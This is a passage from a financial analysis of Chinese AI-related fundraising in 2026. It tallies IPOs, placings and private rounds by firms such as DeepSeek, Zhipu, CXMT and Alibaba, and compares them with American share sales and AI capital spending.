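| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January–June | Victory Giant (circuit boards) | Hong Kong | IPO | 2.9 |
| January–June | Montage, Biren and GigaDevice (chips) | Hong Kong | Three IPOs | 2.5 |
| January–June | MiniMax (AI models) | Hong Kong | IPO | 0.7 |
| May | Moonshot (AI models) | Private | Funding round | 2.0, reported |
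| June | DeepSeek (AI models) | Private | Funding round | 7.4 |
| July | Zhipu (AI models) | Hong Kong | Placing | 4.0 |
| July | Iluvatar CoreX (AI chips) | Hong Kong | Placing | 0.9, target |
| July | MiniMax | Hong Kong | Placing and convertible bonds | 2.0, announced |
| July | CXMT (memory chips) | Shanghai | IPO | 9.8 |
| August | Unitree | Shanghai | IPO | 0.9 |
| August | Alibaba | Hong Kong | Placing | 10.2 |
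| September | Zhipu | Hong Kong | Placing and convertible bonds | 5.0, announced |
| October–November | DeepSeek | Private | Funding round | About 15, reported |
| November | Denglin (AI chips) | Hong Kong | IPO | 0.2 |

These deals add up to about $64 billion, but the list is incomplete. It leaves out the Hong Kong listings of Innolight, which makes optical parts for data centres, and Luxshare, an Apple supplier, both of which Chan counts among the year's largest. Neither is in KPMG's top ten for the first half, so they must have come in July or August.

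The size of DeepSeek's second round is the least certain figure. Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026) put it at 80 to 100 billion yuan in early October, and China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) reported close to $15 billion two weeks later. By November 20, official records listed Tencent, the battery maker CATL and two state telecoms groups among the investors, but DeepSeek had not given any details, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). The figure for Moonshot's May round comes from a brief summary in China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

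Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, raised almost as much as Alibaba in two steps. It completed a HK$31.4 billion placing on July 13, according to TMTPost's *智谱：完成配售新H股募资约314亿港元* (2026). Two months later it announced a second fundraising of HK$39.3 billion, including HK$15.7 billion in new shares (Caixin's *智谱融资393亿港元 7月以来第二次募资* (2026)). The rest was convertible bonds due in 2027. MiniMax also sold convertible bonds due that year. The two companies will have to repay about $3.8 billion in 2027 if their share prices don't rise enough for holders to convert.

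Alibaba got better terms than MiniMax did in July. MiniMax priced its new shares at HK$268, 9.9% below the last close and 19.5% below the five-day average (*根据一般授权配售35,600,000新A类股份*, 2026). That was only HK$1.54 a share above the lowest price allowed by the exchange's 20% limit on discounts. MiniMax also gave up 10.2% of the enlarged company, compared with Alibaba's 3.57%. MiniMax's terms allowed sales to large American institutions even though it too develops AI models, which weakens the theory that US investment rules forced Alibaba to exclude them.

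### CXMT's even bigger IPO

Press reports usually put CXMT's IPO at $8.6 billion, roughly what the company raised from the original 6.688 billion shares at 8.66 yuan each, or 57.9 billion yuan, according to JRJ's *长鑫科技8.66元定价 势成科创板集资王* (2026). But an over-allotment option also let the underwriters sell up to 15% more shares. The underwriters buy these extra shares back on the exchange if the price falls, and the company issues new ones if it rises. CXMT closed its first day at 49 yuan, so it almost certainly issued the new shares, which brings the total to 66.6 billion yuan, or $9.8 billion. This is in line with the figure of over 66 billion yuan in Xinhua's *China's leading memory chipmaker CXMT surges 466 pct after blockbuster IPO* (2026).

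CXMT's shares gained about as much on their first day as Unitree's, but CXMT's gain is easier to justify. Unitree's profit was falling, while CXMT expected a profit of 50 to 57 billion yuan for the first half of 2026. If CXMT earns the same in the second half, the offer price valued the company at five or six times its yearly profit, and the first-day close valued it at about 30 times.

It is debatable whether CXMT is an AI company. In its listing announcement, CXMT says that AI-related business brought in a fairly small part of its revenue up to 2025. It benefits from AI mainly because AI servers use so many memory chips that the chips have become scarce and expensive for everyone. The company warns that demand could fall if large cloud companies slow their spending.

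### Did fundraising gather pace in August?

Chu said the pace picked up in a single week in August. In the table, Chinese companies raised $16.7 billion in July and $11.1 billion in August. Without CXMT, July's total drops to $6.9 billion, and without Alibaba, August's drops to $0.9 billion. One large deal can change which month has the higher total, so longer periods give a better measure of the pace.

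Companies and shareholders sold $47.5 billion of shares in Hong Kong from July to September, according to Bloomberg figures in Business Standard's *AI deal frenzy powers Hong Kong fundraising to a record in Jul-Sep* (2026). That was a record for the period and brought the year's total above $92 billion, which implies an average of about $22 billion in each of the first two quarters. Alibaba's placing explains only part of the increase, because without it the third-quarter total would still have been about two-thirds above that average.

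The acceleration in IPOs came in July. Hong Kong IPOs had raised $41 billion by the beginning of August, the exchange's chief executive said, according to Liu (2026), in *HK IPO fundraising reaches $41b, as another record expected in 2026*. The total for the 11 months to November was HK$410.3 billion (CNFOL's *前十一个月香港新上市公司共130家、募资4102.86亿港元 同比分别增加39.8%和57.3%* (2026)). Together with KPMG's first-half figure, these give a rough timeline:

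| Hong Kong IPOs, 2026 | Raised, HK$ billion | Per month, HK$ billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January–June | 210 | 35 |
| July | 91–112 | 91–112 |
| August–November | 89–109 | 22–27 |

The figures are ranges because the exchange's total for 2025 was 7% higher than KPMG's, so its 2026 figure may be too high by a similar amount. At either end of the ranges, Hong Kong IPOs raised far more in July than in an average month before or after. Hong Kong IPO fundraising was already slowing when FinanceAsia wrote about a faster pace.

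Investors had also become less receptive to share placings. Zhipu's shares soared when it launched its July placing (Cao, *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements*, 2026), but fell by as much as 10.5% when it announced the September deal (Yicai Global, *Z.AI’s Shares Sink on Plan to Raise USD5 Billion*, 2026). Alibaba's shares also fell by as much as 10.5% on August 24.

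In late October, Yicai Global's *Hong Kong Listing Proceeds to Likely Hit Historic Record This Year* (2026) reported that eight of the 14 companies listed in Hong Kong since September had fallen below their offer price on the first day. Public demand was weak in the IPO of Dongshan Precision, a large maker of circuit boards. The public applied for only 0.39 times the shares set aside for it, compared with 8,289 times in Unitree's IPO. The two aren't really comparable, because Dongshan already had mainland shares with a market price, so nobody could expect a 460% gain.

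AI companies such as Zhipu and DeepSeek still raised a lot of money after August, but they relied more on private investors and convertible bonds and less on IPOs. Denglin's IPO in November raised just HK$1.41 billion, according to TechNode's *Chinese GPU maker Denglin Technology raises HK$1.41 billion in Hong Kong IPO* (2026).

### What do the market totals count?

According to Chan, companies raised over $54 billion on the Hong Kong and Shanghai exchanges by late August, compared with about $46 billion in all of 2025. The monthly rate rose by about three-quarters. This total, the most quoted one, comes from the data company LSEG and covers IPOs and secondary listings, in which a company already listed elsewhere joins another exchange. It therefore includes Unitree's IPO, which contributed less than 2%, but not Alibaba's placing.

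Bloomberg's $47.5 billion total includes Alibaba's placing but not Unitree's IPO, because it covers only Hong Kong. It also includes block trades, in which existing shareholders sell large numbers of shares and keep the money, so some of the money never reached a company that could spend it on AI.

Nobody seems to have published AI's share of the LSEG total. In Hong Kong, AI-related IPOs raised nearly HK$100 billion from December to May, about 55% of all IPO money, according to the city's financial secretary (Xinhua's *AI-related IPOs raise nearly 100 bln HKD in Hong Kong* (2026)). In its review of 2026, the accounting firm EY counted HK$213.4 billion raised by technology companies of every kind (Xinhua's *Hong Kong IPO proceeds set to hit 5-year high in 2026* (2026)), which is about half of the year's IPO money. The periods differ, but the similar shares for AI and for all technology suggest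 that the financial secretary defined "AI-related" broadly.

These totals exclude private funding, which for robots is much larger than Unitree's IPO. Investors put 93.5 billion yuan ($13.8 billion) into private Chinese companies and other ventures in embodied AI in the first half of 2026, according to Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion*. That was about five times as much as a year earlier and 15 times what Unitree raised. The money was spread over 322 deals averaging 290 million yuan each.

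The prospect of Unitree's IPO may have helped cause this boom. Yicai attributes investors' enthusiasm partly to the expected IPOs of leading robot makers, along with better AI models and government support. Investors in private companies usually need an IPO or a buyer to get their money back, so a successful listing by one robot maker makes shares in the others more attractive. Liu Yinghang, a partner at the advisory firm Scale Partners, warned that the bubble would keep growing if valuations rose while robots remained limited to research, marketing and demonstrations.

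### Was it only AI?

Shein, the online fashion retailer founded in China, went public in Hong Kong within two weeks of Unitree's debut. It raised $1.7 billion at a valuation of about $27 billion, Chan reports. In *Unitree vs. Shein*, Gordon (2026) puts Shein's 2025 revenue at $41.2 billion and its profit at about $2 billion.

| | Shein | Unitree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raised | $1.7 billion | $0.9 billion |
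| Value at the IPO | $27 billion | $9 billion |
| 2025 revenue | $41.2 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Value divided by revenue | 0.7 | 36 |

Unitree was worth $50 billion at the end of its first day of trading, nearly twice as much as Shein, but had less than a hundredth of Shein's revenue.

Jacob Cooke, who runs the consultancy WPIC, told Chan that AI was absorbing money that investors might otherwise have risked on a company like Shein. This is probably part of the explanation, but Shein also had its own problems. The United States and the European Union had ended the customs exemption for small packages that had kept its prices low, and its valuation had already fallen from $100 billion in 2022 to $64 billion in 2024.

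AI increased the amount of money raised in 2026, but investors in Hong Kong also bought shares in companies with no connection to AI. The second- and third-largest IPOs of the first half were by Muyuan, a pig farmer, and Eastroc, which makes energy drinks. They raised HK$12.1 billion and HK$11.1 billion, each around twice as much as MiniMax raised in its IPO.

### The American share sales

| 2026 | Type | Billion dollars | Compared with Alibaba's placing |
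| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | Sale of new shares | Nearly 85 | 8.3 times |
| SpaceX | IPO | 75 | 7.4 times |
| Intel | Sale of new shares | 20 | 2.0 times |
| Alibaba | Placing | 10.2 | – |

Alibaba's placing was the world's third-largest sale of new shares by a listed company in 2026 up to that point, after Alphabet's and Intel's, according to the Reuters report in The Standard. It was an eighth of the size of Alphabet's.

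KPMG puts SpaceX's IPO at $86.3 billion. That is almost exactly 15% above LSEG's figure, so KPMG very probably included an over-allotment option that LSEG left out, as with CXMT. SpaceX is also only partly an AI company.

China is much closer to the United States in IPO fundraising if SpaceX is left out. Hong Kong and Shanghai had about 21% of the world's IPO money by late August, and the American exchange Nasdaq had 55%, according to LSEG. Hong Kong and Shanghai's share was $54 billion, so Nasdaq's works out at roughly $141 billion. SpaceX raised more than half of that. Without it, Nasdaq would have raised about $66 billion, a fifth more than Hong Kong and Shanghai.

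### $791 billion against $118 billion

The gap in spending is much wider. The investment manager Capital Group estimates AI-related capital expenditure at $791 billion for Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, and $118 billion for ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. The American total is 6.7 times the Chinese one, or 5.4 times per company, because it covers five companies rather than four.

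These amounts are probably estimates for the whole of 2026, made on July 31, although Reuters wrote that spending "reached" them as of that date, which suggests the money had already been spent. Alibaba was spending about $10 billion a quarter at the time. If the $118 billion covered only January to July, the other three Chinese companies must have spent about $95 billion in those seven months, which is hard to believe.

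The estimate also excludes private AI developers, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and computing power that companies rent instead of buying. A dollar probably buys more construction in China than in the United States, so the difference in buildings may be smaller than the difference in spending. The difference in advanced chips is probably larger than the difference in spending.

Little suggests that the gap has closed since July. Alibaba, for example, spent less in the September quarter than in the June quarter.

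### Why do Chinese companies spend less?

Reuters gives US export controls as part of the reason. Chinese companies can't freely buy Nvidia's most advanced chips, which are one of the largest costs of an American AI data centre. A company that has the money for these chips but not permission to buy them has to spend less, wait, or buy Chinese chips, which may be in short supply. Alibaba's warning that it might build fewer data centres than planned after new export controls fits this explanation well.

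The controls also direct money to Chinese chipmakers. About a fifth of the $64 billion in the table went to companies that make chips. Yangtze Memory, another memory-chip maker, is waiting to raise 33 billion yuan in Shanghai (TechNode's *NAND maker YMTC’s RMB33 billion Shanghai IPO application accepted* (2026)). An American AI company can buy from Nvidia, whereas Chinese investors are also paying to build up the suppliers.

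In *China’s AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days*, Dina (2026) goes further, arguing that American pressure is feeding the funding boom. Dina's main example is DeepSeek, whose founder had funded it himself for three years. He reportedly decided to raise $7.4 billion after seeing Anthropic's preview of its Mythos model in April. But this is evidence that a strong competitor, not export controls, made him look for money. DeepSeek might well have raised the same amount even if it could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted.

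Cheaper models are another possible reason. Reuters reports that the lack of Nvidia chips has pushed Chinese companies to develop models that need less computing power, and therefore less capital. But these companies still need money. Even DeepSeek sought over $20 billion from investors within about six months. Moonshot's Kimi K3 model attracted so many users after its release in July that the company struggled to find enough computing power. A cheaper model can increase total spending if it attracts enough new customers.

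American companies also have more ways to pay. The Alphabet and Intel share sales together equal only 13% of the $791 billion, and Intel isn't one of the five companies. Most of the rest has to come from profits and borrowing, so comparing share sales alone understates how much more money American companies can raise. Reuters notes that companies around the world raise most of their AI money through debt, and that lenders are starting to reach their limits. That may explain why even Alphabet, one of the most profitable companies in the world, decided to sell shares.

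### Same strategy, different scale

The two share sales were similar in size relative to spending, which supports Winston Ma's view that American and Chinese technology giants are following the same strategy. Alphabet's share sale equals about 11% of the five American companies' estimated capital expenditure, and Alibaba's about 9% of the four Chinese companies'. Both companies had profitable older businesses and other sources of money, but sold new shares to help pay for AI.

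The argument that scale matters more rests on costs that don't shrink with the size of the company. If training a leading model takes $5 billion of equipment, a company that spends $158 billion a year can afford to try several approaches, even if most fail. A company that spends $30 billion has to choose more carefully, and it needs the same equipment to serve its customers.

The difference in spending has not so far kept Chinese companies from making good models. According to China Money Network, Microsoft, Amazon and Google were discussing deals in September to offer Moonshot's Kimi to their cloud customers. This suggests they expected customers to find it useful. Spending probably matters more for serving users, because each additional user needs computing power. Moonshot had difficulty with this after July, and a deal with the American cloud companies would be one way to address it.

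Chinese companies are unlikely to close the gap by selling shares. Moonshot hopes to raise $3 billion in a Hong Kong IPO in early 2027, and Kling, the video-generation business of the app company Kuaishou, hopes to raise at least $1 billion (TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI reportedly picks banks for Hong Kong IPO* (2026)). With Yangtze Memory's IPO, these sales would raise about $9 billion, roughly a tenth of what Alphabet raised in one sale.
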